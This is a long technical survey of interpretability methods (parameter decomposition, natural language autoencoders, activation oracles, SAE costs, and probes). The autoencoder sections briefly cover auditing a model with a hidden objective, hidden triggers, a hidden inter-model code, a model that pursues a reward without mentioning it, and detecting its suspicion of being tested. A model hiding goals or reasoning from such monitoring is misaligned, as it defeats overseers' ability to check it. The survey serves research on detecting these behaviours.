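For example, suppose the matrix W in the toy model of superposition has the columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), one for each feature. The correct components are three copies of W, each with all but one column set to zero, and they add up to W. If only the third feature is active, with strength 2, the third component alone gives (1.2, 1.6), just as W does. Each component is also simple because it has rank one, which means it reads from one direction and writes to one direction. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, could find only two parts because W has only two rows.

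### Attribution-based and stochastic decomposition

Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), has three loss terms, one for each property:

faithfulness = mean squared difference between θ and ΣP_c

minimality = D(output with θ, output with the k most important components)

simplicity = Σ|λ|^p over the active components, with p below 1

Here θ is the list of original weights, P_c is a component, and D measures how far apart two outputs are. The λs are the singular values of a component's matrices. A matrix of rank one has only one non-zero singular value, so the last term favours low-rank matrices. APD chooses the k components using attributions, which are gradient-based estimates of how much each component contributes to the output.

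Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks. In two toy models, one with five features in two dimensions and one with 40 features in ten, the components pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.998 and 0.996, but were about 11% and 7% too short. The smaller model was hard to decompose and needed a special adjustment.

A harder test used a network with 50 neurons that computes 100 functions, so several neurons together compute each function. APD found a component for every function, although some components also contained part of a second function. This mixing was more common when the 50 neurons were spread over two layers.

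APD is impractical for larger networks because each component takes as much memory as the whole network, the method works only for a narrow range of k, and its attributions can be poor estimates of the effect of removing a component.

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), released later in 2025, splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. A small trained function estimates each subcomponent's causal importance g on a given input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between g and 1. If g is 0.2, for example, the subcomponent may keep anywhere from 20% to 100% of its strength. The loss is:

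loss = faithfulness + β₁ × error with all layers masked + β₂ × error with one layer masked at a time + β₃ × Σ|g|^p

"Masked" means multiplied by these random numbers, and the error is the change in the network's output. The last term pushes every subcomponent's importance towards zero, but the error terms push it back up if masking that subcomponent changes the output.

SPD recovered the directions in both toy models with a cosine similarity of 1.000 and lengths within about 1%. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* also tested the argument about linear layers by inserting a matrix that copies its input into the five-feature model. The correct decomposition has seven subcomponents, five for the features and two for the two-dimensional copying matrix, which has rank two. SPD found these seven and left its spare subcomponents close to zero, while APD failed. SPD also decomposed a three-layer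 version of the 100-function network (with 102 functions), though its results on the multi-layer networks varied with the random seed.

The 100-function network also shows that ground truth can be incomplete. The researchers knew which functions it computed but were unsure how its output matrix was organised. APD had split that matrix into about 100 parts, one for each function. SPD found a single part of rank 50, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* concludes that APD was wrong because of a badly chosen k. This is plausible, but it is weak evidence for SPD's accuracy, since the answer came partly from SPD. When β₃ was set too high, SPD also split the matrix into about one part per function, but the reconstruction error rose, which would at least warn a user of the problem.

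### A decomposed language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), which Goodfire published in May, used a successor to SPD on a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The model is about 120 times smaller than Llama-3.1-8B, which several of the neuron studies used. Researchers had previously used SPD on one layer of GPT-2 Small, but not on a full language model.

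The new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds two loss terms to SPD. One uses masks that an optimiser has chosen to do as much damage as possible. To see why random masks are not enough, suppose 100 subcomponents are judged not to matter, but removing any one of them changes an output by 0.01, upwards for half of them and downwards for the rest. Under random masks these changes mostly cancel, leaving an error of about 0.03. An optimiser could remove only the 50 whose removal raises the output, which would change it by 0.5.

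The other new term discourages subcomponents that combine unrelated computations. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a subcomponent seemed to do one thing when its input was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative, much like the two poles of a neuron. For a subcomponent that is fully important on n tokens in a batch, this penalty is proportional to n × log₂(1 + n). If two computations are each needed on three different tokens, the formula gives 6 × log₂7 ≈ 16.8 for one merged subcomponent and 2 × 3 × log₂4 = 12 for two separate ones. The ordinary importance penalty would be the same in both cases.

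The language model's 24 decomposed matrices yielded about 10,000 subcomponents in use. On average, 205 of them were important for each token. Nobody knows the correct decomposition of this model, so the main test is how well the model works when the supposedly unimportant subcomponents are changed or removed. The last column of the table gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when its loss matched the altered model's.

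| Weights used | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Less important subcomponents randomly weakened | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The 12% is similar to the 10% that Gao and colleagues reported for GPT-4, although their SAE replaced the activations at only one layer. The comparison is rough because the two models differ so much.

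Optimised masks did far more damage. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation, 3.84 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues say the decomposition is clearly not robust at that point, but argue that complete robustness would not be desirable. The subcomponents therefore do not fully meet the requirement that unimportant parts be removable in any combination, since a long enough search finds combinations that change the predictions greatly.

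VPD did better than transcoders on feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The number of transcoder latents in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. A stable count may still be wrong, and the count depends on the definition of "in use" (the figure of 10,000 comes from a different threshold).

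### What the subcomponents reveal

VPD outputs a list of small pieces of weight matrices, called subcomponents, each with the texts on which it matters. One responds to the word "it", and another to coordinating conjunctions such as "and" and "but". In a test where a language model had to spot the one example that did not belong with the others, VPD's subcomponents did about as well as ordinary transcoder latents, once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

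The pieces can also span several attention heads, whereas circuit studies such as ACDC treat each head as a unit. One head in the second layer attends mostly to the previous token, so researchers would usually call it a previous-token head. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to a pair of subcomponents spread over several heads. Removing the pair's contribution eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head where that attention had been moderate or strong.

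They also traced how the model closes a bracket. After "< u , v", it gives ">" a probability of 0.547. A circuit of 14 subcomponents predicts ">" correctly when everything outside it is scaled down to its estimated importance, but fails completely when an optimiser chooses the masks. Removing two of these subcomponents from the full model reduced the probability to 0.046, so the prediction depends on them. A circuit that had to work under optimised masks was much larger, with 162 subcomponents for the same prediction one token pair earlier, after "u".

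Even these larger circuits aren't a complete algorithm. They include estimates of how strongly one subcomponent influences another, but don't show how several combine when they pass through a non-linear function, so the circuit alone isn't enough to calculate the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues also left out the matrices that turn tokens into activations and activations into token scores.

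As a practical test, the researchers edited one subcomponent by hand. It was active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)", and they changed the direction it writes to so that the model would produce a surprised face, ":o". The edit worked but also affected other text. They compared it with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. With 947 training examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the manual edit, both near emoticons and elsewhere. With ten examples, LoRA had fewer side effects near emoticons but not elsewhere. The researchers deliberately chose a task that suited their method, so the result shows that such edits are possible but not that they usually work better than LoRA.

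### How a natural language autoencoder works

With both parameter decomposition and SAEs, someone still has to work out what each part means. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) directly produces a written description of an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models.

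An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If h is the activation and ĥ is the rebuilt version, then:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

explained variance = 1 − average loss / average squared distance of h from the mean activation

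For example, if h is (0.6, 0.8) and ĥ is (0.8, 0.6), the loss is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If the average loss is also 0.08, and the average squared distance of activations from their mean is 0.4, the explained variance is 1 − 0.08/0.4 = 80%.

Training has two stages. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, first reads snippets of text and describes the features a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to produce these descriptions from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the description. This gives an explained variance of about 30–40%.

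In the second stage, the verbaliser writes its own descriptions, and reinforcement learning trains it to write ones from which the reconstructor can accurately rebuild the activation. The reconstructor also learns to use the descriptions better. This raised the explained variance to 60–80%. In early experiments without the first stage, some descriptions became garbled even as the explained variance rose.

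The J-lens also translates internal vectors into language, but its output is a ranked list of tokens. An NLA's description can also express how ideas are connected. After Claude Opus 4.6 had written the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the NLA's description suggested that the model was already planning to end the next line with "rabbit".

### What a good reconstruction does and does not prove

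A high explained variance shows that the description contains enough information for the reconstructor to recover much of the activation, but not that the description is true. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA's description included the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a specific source that did not appear in the text. A false detail like this can still help the reconstructor because it identifies the right topic. A false sentence also adds little to the loss if it barely changes the reconstruction.

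The verbaliser is also a full language model, so it can add plausible guesses that go beyond the activation. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes the method as "turning Claude's thoughts into text", which is a stronger claim than reconstruction alone can support.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for invented content by running the NLA for Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the claims that could be checked against the text and judged whether they were true. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed about the same throughout training. Most false claims were somewhat related to the text, and claims about its general theme were more reliable than claims about details such as names and quotations.

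True claims recurred more often than false ones in the descriptions of several nearby tokens, and deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more. But the amount of damage is too noisy to settle whether a particular claim is true. Repetition isn't proof either, because the verbaliser could produce the same plausible but false claim at every token.

The two models could also develop a private code, with information hidden in details such as word choice or order. To test this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The explained variance fell only slightly, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. It fell much more when they shortened the descriptions or removed contradictions, but those changes also remove information.

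All these checks on invented content concern the input text. Users mostly want to know what the model is planning or whether it suspects a test, and no text contains the answer, so researchers will find it harder to catch the NLA inventing a motive than inventing a quotation.

### Checking descriptions through interventions

Editing a description can partly test claims about the model's internal state. For the couplet, the researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and changed related words to match. The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into activations, and the researchers added a multiple of the difference between them to the model's own activation. When the multiple was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". But the intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some endings made little sense.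 In Opus 4.6, replacing the original activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description did not change the rhyme.

This test could succeed just because the edited description contained the word "mouse". In a better experiment, the researchers asked the model for an odd number while its system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a direction that made odd answers more common, and it worked better than a random direction. The edit didn't name the desired answer, so this is stronger evidence that the description captured something the model used. However, the original behaviour was fragile and did not appear when the researchers ran the experiment through Anthropic's public interface.

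Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used five kinds of test where they could predict what an activation should contain. Scores improved during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the Opus 4.6 NLA's score rose from 83% to 86%. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five, so the tests are useful for comparing NLAs but don't show that such tasks require one.

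An NLA cannot provide an inventory of features. It writes a new description for each activation, and two descriptions may use different words for the same property. It doesn't identify which part of the activation led to a sentence, so there is no unit to count or switch off. A researcher can count how often descriptions mention a topic, but that count doesn't estimate how often the model represents it. In one safety test, which sampled 50 tokens from each response, suspicion of being tested appeared less often in the NLA's descriptions than in the model's own written reasoning.

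When an NLA's description omits a topic, that is also only weak evidence that the activation doesn't contain it. In an audit of a model with a known hidden objective, descriptions from one layer's NLA included the objective, but those from a later layer's NLA did not. A model may also be unable to put some information into words, and the researchers give the example of a hidden trigger that other methods can detect.

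The toy model of superposition can't be used to test NLAs, because an NLA needs a network that can generate text. NLAs therefore depend on the partial checks available in language models, while parameter decomposition can be tested on a small network with known mechanisms.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle also takes an activation as input, but answers a question about it, such as "What language is this text in?" It is trained on questions with known answers. For example, a conversation might begin with an instruction to mention quantum mechanics in the next reply. The oracle receives an activation from that conversation and is asked how the assistant will respond. The correct answer, taken from the instruction, is that the assistant will mention quantum mechanics.

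This makes an oracle easier to train and test on known facts, but researchers can supply correct answers for only a narrow range of questions. Training an NLA requires no such answers after the initial summaries, because each activation is its own target. Researchers can ask an oracle about a specific detail that an NLA's description might leave out, but, as with a probe, they have to think of the question first.

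Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned NLA verbalisers into oracles by training them on questions and answers. These oracles did better than ones with no earlier training on activations. But a simpler form of preparation, training the model to reproduce the text just before an activation, often worked about as well and required less compute. After the largest amounts of this simpler training, some oracles failed to answer the question in one test and produced attempts at the preceding text instead.

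The oracles were also unreliable in ways that a single accuracy score might not show. Small changes in a question's wording raised or lowered scores by up to ten percentage points. When asked about a response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers trained the oracles on a single, narrow set of questions, so better-trained oracles might make fewer such errors.

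Invented answers are harder to spot with an oracle than with an NLA because the researcher's question suggests what to say. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the model switched languages, even though nobody had asked about it. If a researcher had asked an oracle whether the model thought the user spoke Russian, a "yes" could have been a guess based on the question.

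## What the methods cost

Finding features in a language model involves five separate costs. Researchers have to run the model on text to collect activations, store those activations, train a dictionary, describe and score its units, and then apply the result to new text. Each cost grows for different reasons:

| Cost | Model size | Number of units | Rarity of the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting activations | Grows | No effect, since one run serves every unit | Grows |
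| Storing activations | Grows, since each activation is a longer list | No effect | Grows |
| Training a dictionary | Grows | Grows | Grows, since rare features need wider dictionaries |
| Describing and scoring | Little effect | Grows in proportion | Grows if wider dictionaries add units |
| Use on new text | Grows | Grows | No effect |

### Collecting and storing activations

Running a language model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token. Gemma-2-2B has about 2.6 billion weights, so each token takes about 5.2 billion operations. The number of tokens needed is the number of examples wanted divided by how often the feature occurs. Finding forty examples of a feature that occurs once in a million tokens requires about 40 million tokens, or about 40 billion if the feature occurs once in a billion.

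Paulo and colleagues collected activations from 10 million tokens for dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B. On average, 15% of a layer's latents were never active, and 30% were active no more than 200 times. With dictionaries of about 16,000 latents, only around 10% were active that rarely. When the text was closer to the dictionaries' training data, only 1% of the latents in the larger dictionaries were never active, so better-chosen text can partly make up for having less of it.

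Storing activations takes a lot of space because each one contains thousands of numbers. In Gemma-2-2B, an activation has 2,304 numbers, which take 4.6 kilobytes at two bytes each. A billion tokens therefore take 4.6 terabytes for one place in the model, and about 360 terabytes for three places in each of its 26 layers. Developers can avoid this storage by discarding activations as soon as a dictionary has trained on them, but then they have to run the model again for the next dictionary.

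Google DeepMind's two Gemma Scope releases show the scale of the full process. For the first, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) stored about 20 pebibytes of activations and used more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, which Google DeepMind also gave as about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes, almost five times as much, and trained dictionaries with more than a trillion parameters in total.

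### Training a dictionary

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder, each with one weight for every pair of a latent and an activation coordinate. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so for d coordinates and n latents:

operations per token ≈ 6 × 2 × d × n = 12dn

For Gemma-2-2B, this formula gives 0.45 billion operations with 16,384 latents and 29 billion with about a million. Running the model therefore takes more compute than training the narrow dictionary but less than training the wide one. The formula somewhat overstates the compute for designs that skip calculations for inactive latents.

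Wider dictionaries also need more training data. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to finish training an SAE for GPT-4 grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the dictionary's width. Since the compute per token is proportional to n, total compute grows as n^1.65. Doubling the width takes about three times as much compute, and increasing it tenfold takes about 45 times as much. They expected this relationship to break down eventually, because each latent would otherwise have less and less data to learn from.

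Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 100 times more compute would reduce its reconstruction error only slightly. The error would be about 0.17 with 1% of GPT-4's training compute and about 0.15 with as much compute as GPT-4 itself. Both figures are extrapolated from a curve for a single layer.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) similarly wrote in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that finding all the features in all layers of Claude 3 Sonnet would take much more compute than training the model had. The model could list every London borough, but in their dictionary of 34 million latents they found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. They estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion working latents before it had one dedicated to a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. If compute kept growing with dictionary size at the rate OpenAI found, going from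 16 million latents to a billion would take about 900 times as much compute.

These estimates are for finding everything. A researcher who wants only common features can use a much smaller dictionary.

### What the alternatives take

Researchers who read neurons directly don't have to train a dictionary. They still have to collect activations and describe the units, but they have far fewer units to describe. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of 32 layers, or 458,752 in total. Counting each neuron's positive and negative poles separately doubles that to 917,504, which is about 6% of the number of latents in OpenAI's dictionary for a single layer of GPT-4.

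Training a parameter decomposition also takes memory and compute. Each APD component is as large as the original network, so splitting Bushnaq and colleagues' 67-million-parameter model into 10,000 components would produce 670 billion numbers. SPD and VPD use rank-one components, each of which needs 2,000 numbers for a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix instead of a million. But each training step still runs the network with several sets of masks, and searching for the most damaging masks adds more runs.

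NLA training updates two full language models, and the verbaliser has to write up to about 500 tokens for each activation, whereas an SAE encodes each activation with a single matrix multiplication.

### Using the result on new text

The NLA still takes a lot of compute after training. Describing the activation at every token of a 1,000-token answer could require generating up to 500,000 tokens with a model as large as the one under study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled only 50 tokens per response in one safety test, which reduces the maximum to 25,000 generated tokens per response.

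Running an SAE's encoder takes about 2dn operations per token, where d is the width of the activations it reads and n is the number of latents. An encoder with 16,384 latents at one place in Gemma-2-2B adds 1.5% to the computation needed to run the model. Running encoders of this size at three places in every layer would more than double the computation, and a single encoder with a million latents would nearly double it.

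A user who wants to monitor one latent can sometimes avoid most of this computation. With a JumpReLU SAE, one dot product is enough to tell whether the latent is active. A TopK SAE keeps only the strongest latents active, so the user has to calculate all of them to check one. Neurons need no extra calculation, because the model already computes their activations.

### The price of a description

Most published prices for descriptions are the fees that companies charge for access to a language model. They depend on the model and the date, and on how many tokens each description requires. Boggust and colleagues give the formula:

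cost = input price × (instructions + examples) + output price × description

In a 2025 study of semantic regexes, the prompt for a typical latent contained 993 tokens of instructions and 237 tokens of examples, and the description took 33 tokens. GPT-4o-mini cost $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, so each latent cost $0.0002 to describe, compared with $0.0034 using GPT-4o. Ordinary prose descriptions cost about the same. At these prices, describing all 319,488 latents in a set of dictionaries for GPT-2 Small would cost $65 with GPT-4o-mini or $1,088 with GPT-4o. The instructions are the same for every latent and make up four-fifths of the input, so a discount for repeated text would lower the cost.

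Using a more expensive model hardly changed the detection scores for semantic regexes. On a sample of 520 latents, the average score was 0.81 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.82 with the more expensive GPT-4o, though each model also scored its own regexes.

Paulo and colleagues estimated that describing a million latents with Llama 3.1 70B would cost $200, which is probably too low. Their scoring estimates imply a price of about $0.34 per million tokens. They showed the model 40 examples of 32 tokens each for every latent, so at that price the examples alone would cost about $435.

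Agents that test and revise their descriptions cost more. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured InterpAgent on 26 latents with GPT-4o-mini in 2026:

| | One call | InterpAgent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to the language model | 1 | 13 | 13 |
| Tokens | 727 | 16,867 | 23 |
| Time | 7.4 seconds | 176.3 seconds | 24 |
| Cost | $0.0002 | $0.0061 | 34 |

They also projected the cost with other models, estimated $0.124 per feature for GPT-5.4, and concluded that the cost stays under $0.13 even with a frontier model. But the same projection gives $0.002 for GPT-4o-mini, less than a third of the cost they measured. In their price list, GPT-5.4 is about 67 times as expensive as GPT-4o-mini for both input and output. If GPT-5.4 used the same number of tokens, the measured cost would rise to about $0.41 per feature.

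### The price of checking

Testing a description usually costs more than writing it, because the scorer has to read many more passages than the describer. These are estimates for 100,000 latents with 100 passages each. The first two columns come from Paulo and colleagues and the last from Chen, who used the commercial model Jev in 2026:

| Test | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
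| Detection | $588 | $5,500 | $58 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 | — |
| Simulation, whole passage at once | $3,600 | $31,500 | — |
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 | $931 |

Comparing embeddings costs even less, about $50, because a small model can do it. Simulating a whole passage at once requires the scorer's probabilities for tokens in its prompt, which providers of the leading closed models did not offer. Researchers using those models had to simulate one token at a time, which is far more expensive.

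Jev's simulation price is for a scale with two levels, active or not. With ten levels, the price rises to $2,222 because Jev receives the full scale again for every token. The two-level scale gave slightly less accurate predictions on GPT-2 XL neurons.

The price also depends on how much text the test uses. Chen projects that simulation for 425,984 latents, one dictionary of 16,384 for each layer of Gemma-2-2B, would cost $794 and take 156 hours. That assumes 640 tokens per latent, a fifth of the amount used for the $931 figure. Using less text could make scores less reliable, since they already depend heavily on which examples the test samples.

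### Describing 16 million latents

Multiplying the prices above by the 16 million latents in OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 gives a rough cost for describing all of them:

| Work on each latent | Price per latent | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One description by GPT-4o-mini | $0.0002 | $3,200 |
| One description by GPT-4o | $0.0034 | $54,000 |
| InterpAgent with GPT-4o-mini, measured | $0.0061 | $98,000 |
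| Description, detection and fuzzing by Llama 3.1 70B | $0.0128 | $205,000 |
| InterpAgent with GPT-5.4, published projection | $0.124 | $2 million |
| InterpAgent with GPT-5.4, scaled from the measured cost | $0.41 | $6.5 million |

The totals are calculated estimates, and nobody has published the actual cost of such a project. They leave out the cost of training the dictionary and of running GPT-4 on enough text to find examples for its rarest latents. They also cover only one layer, so 50 layers with dictionaries of the same size would cost 50 times as much. However, about 7% of the latents are dead and need no description, which would reduce the cost.

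InterpAgent takes 176 seconds per latent, so working through the dictionary one latent at a time would take about 89 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would cut that to about a month.

Researchers could use cheap methods on every latent and a more expensive one on those that score worst. Generating one description per latent would cost $3,200, and scoring them all by embedding would cost about $8,000. Running InterpAgent with GPT-4o-mini on the worst 5% would add about $4,900, for a total of roughly $16,000. However, embedding scores agreed poorly with people's ratings, so researchers could end up choosing the wrong latents for further work.

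### Paying for fewer descriptions

For any given question, most latents are irrelevant. A researcher studying how a model completes one kind of sentence can ignore every latent that is inactive on those sentences and most of the active ones.

Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, turn this idea into a procedure for cross-layer transcoders. PIE first estimates how much each latent contributes to the task, then keeps a fixed number for each prompt and describes only those. To estimate a latent's contribution, it compares a normal prompt with a corrupted one:

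score = Σ (change in the latent's strength × its direction) · gradient

The sum covers every layer the latent writes to, and the gradient at each layer measures how a small change there would affect the answer. Suppose a latent writes the direction (0.6, 0.8) to one layer, has strength 2 on the normal prompt and 0.5 on the corrupted one, and the gradient is (1, 0.5). Its score is (2 − 0.5) × (0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1.5. One backward pass provides the gradients for all latents. Testing latents one at a time takes far more runs and worked less well, because removing a single latent often had no effect.

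On the indirect object identification task, 100 latents chosen this way reproduced the output of Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B about as well as 4,000 chosen at random from those active on the prompt. The paper's figure of a 40-fold saving comes from this comparison, but random choice is a weak baseline. An existing attribution method, adapted to transcoders, did almost as well as PIE's basic score (a KL divergence of 1.15 against 1.13 on Llama, where lower is better), so the saving comes mainly from using attribution rather than from PIE's particular score.

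A refined version of PIE also looks for latents that matter mainly in combination. It tests borderline latents together with ones already selected and calculates:

synergy = effect of both − effect of the first − effect of the second

One borderline latent in Llama, for tokens that start with "J", had positive synergy with a latent for given names, and PIE kept it. With this synergy check, 50 latents per prompt worked about as well as 75 without it. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction in the cost of interpretation.

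The final bill could fall by a smaller or larger amount. The limit of 50 applies to each prompt, but the researcher must describe every distinct latent PIE selects across all prompts. If the prompts share most of their latents, dropping 25 per prompt may remove few from the combined list. The extra tests also use compute, and 25 fewer descriptions at $0.0002 each save only half a cent.

The 50 latents selected for each prompt reproduced only 30% of Llama's preference for the right name and 34% of Gemma's. Pruning also cannot help a researcher find unexpected features, because the chosen prompts determine which latents PIE considers.

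### Cheaper evidence and reused descriptions

Researchers can also reduce the compute needed to gather evidence for the describer. VocabProj, a method from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, interprets a feature from the tokens it promotes. It needs one matrix multiplication per feature and no search for active examples. In Gemma-2-2B, that multiplication takes about a quarter of the compute needed to run the model on one token. For 65,536 latents, VocabProj would take about 1/670 of the compute needed to run the model on 10 million tokens.

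TokenChange saves less compute on large dictionaries because it runs the model on 1,024 tokens (32 prompts of 32 tokens) for each feature, while an ordinary search for examples serves all features at once. Compared with a search of 10 million tokens, TokenChange uses fewer tokens only when describing fewer than about 9,800 features. Neither method changes the price of the call that writes the description.

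The cheapest option is to reuse descriptions that others have already generated. Paulo and colleagues, with Neuronpedia, released descriptions for several sets of dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reused published descriptions in their experiments, after checking on 1,080 features that these matched the ones they generated themselves.

Descriptions can be reused only with the dictionary they were written for. A team that trains its own SAE, even on the same model, will get many latents that differ from the ones described. Neuron descriptions are easier to reuse because everyone who uses a given model has the same neurons, at least until someone trains it further.

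### Hours of human work

The clearest comparison with manual work comes from a small transformer for Python code, trained so that most of its weights are zero. Researchers had spent about one working day analyzing its circuits by hand and identified four neurons that help it close quotation marks. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that InterpAgent, which searched the network's neurons directly without an SAE, found two of the four in under two minutes.

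The two times cover different work. InterpAgent takes about three minutes to refine a single description, so the two minutes can only cover the search. The search used 1,600 prompts in 16 categories, with separate categories for single and double quotation marks, so someone already had to know which distinctions to look for. One of the missing neurons was active for both kinds of quotation mark, so it could not distinguish between the categories. The manual analysis also showed how the neurons combine to close the quotation, which was outside the scope of the search.

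Automation also leaves people with a lot to read. At ten seconds per description, one person would need about 22 working years to read all 16 million for OpenAI's dictionary.

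## What the methods are good for, compared with cheaper tools

An accurate map of a network's features may not be worth its cost if a cheaper tool does the same job. Someone who can name the concept they want to detect can train a probe on examples, and someone who wants a model to behave differently can change the prompt. Cheaper alternatives are harder to find when nobody knows what to look for.

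### Detecting a concept that someone can name

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. They trained detectors to identify harmful intent in users' prompts to a chat model, then tested them on prompts similar to the training set and on unfamiliar ones, including jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request. They compared the sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a linear probe, which learns a single direction in the model's activations.

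The linear probe was almost perfect on both tests. The best single latent could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 latents did well on prompts similar to the training data but clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones, and further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half of that gap. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority, but kept SAEs as one of its tools and released Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

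Linear probes also did worse on unfamiliar prompts when given the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had lost information about harmful intent. This can happen even when the reconstruction is close to the original overall. For example, suppose an activation is (1, 0.2), with the concept represented by the second number, and the SAE reconstructs it as (1, 0). The reconstruction keeps 96% of the activation's squared length, but a probe can't use it to detect the concept.

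In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for conditions that might favour SAEs. They used 113 yes-or-no classification datasets and made the task harder in four ways: few training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. If latents correspond to real concepts, a probe that chooses among them should be less likely to learn an accidental pattern from poor data.

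SAE probes did best on some datasets, as any method will if there are enough datasets. To allow for this, Kantamneni and colleagues tried several ordinary methods and kept the one that did best on validation data, then checked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved test scores. It did not do so consistently. SAE latents revealed mislabelled examples and accidental patterns in some datasets, but simple methods without an SAE could find these too.

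Linear probes also take little data and compute to train. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted a direction for harmful intent in 12 small models from 100 labelled examples per class. The average area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was 0.982, which means a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one 98.2% of the time. With false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts, the direction detected 79.7% of harmful ones. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, then among 100,000 prompts this detector would catch about 80 of the 100 harmful ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so even a very good probe may need a second check.

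The best recent evidence for SAEs in detection comes from text written by AI. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, recorded each latent's highest activation in a document and trained a simple classifier on these values. In one version, they kept only latents whose descriptions passed an accuracy threshold, so that a person could see which described properties led to a decision. The table gives F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for detectors trained on the same 610,000 documents:

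| Detector | Similar texts | Unfamiliar texts (COLING) | Unfamiliar texts (RAID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuned as a detector | 98.0 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| All SAE latents | 92.6 | 92.2 | 91.8 |
| Only SAE latents with accurate descriptions | 91.0 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Features of grammar and style | 77.9 | 72.0 | 73.5 |

The SAE classifiers lost to the fine-tuned model on similar texts but beat it on unfamiliar ones, by 17 points on COLING. The SAE may not be the reason, because most of the gain seems to come from leaving the language model unchanged. These latents came from the original Gemma, and when Dugan and colleagues used latents from the fine-tuned Gemma instead, the score on the same COLING texts was only 76.1. A linear probe on the original Gemma's activations might have gained as much, but the main comparison does not include one. Dugan and colleagues acknowledge that earlier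 studies found SAE classifiers no better than linear probes, and they present readable decisions as the main benefit.

Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons could detect harmful text without any training, since using neurons requires neither a dictionary nor labels. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on the examples that activated them most strongly, their descriptions and the words they promote according to the J-lens. The chosen neurons generally did better than keyword search or a search for similar text, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons are therefore useful for a first search, or for a concept with no labelled examples yet. With a few hundred labels, a trained classifier is usually the better choice.

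Researchers can also use labels to select neurons, but a good detector made this way does not show where the model stores a concept. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) trained a sparse probe to predict when Gemma 3 4B would answer trivia questions wrongly. The probe used 9 of the model's 348,160 neurons and had an AUROC of 0.811. On biomedical questions, eight neurons were enough for an AUROC of 0.974.

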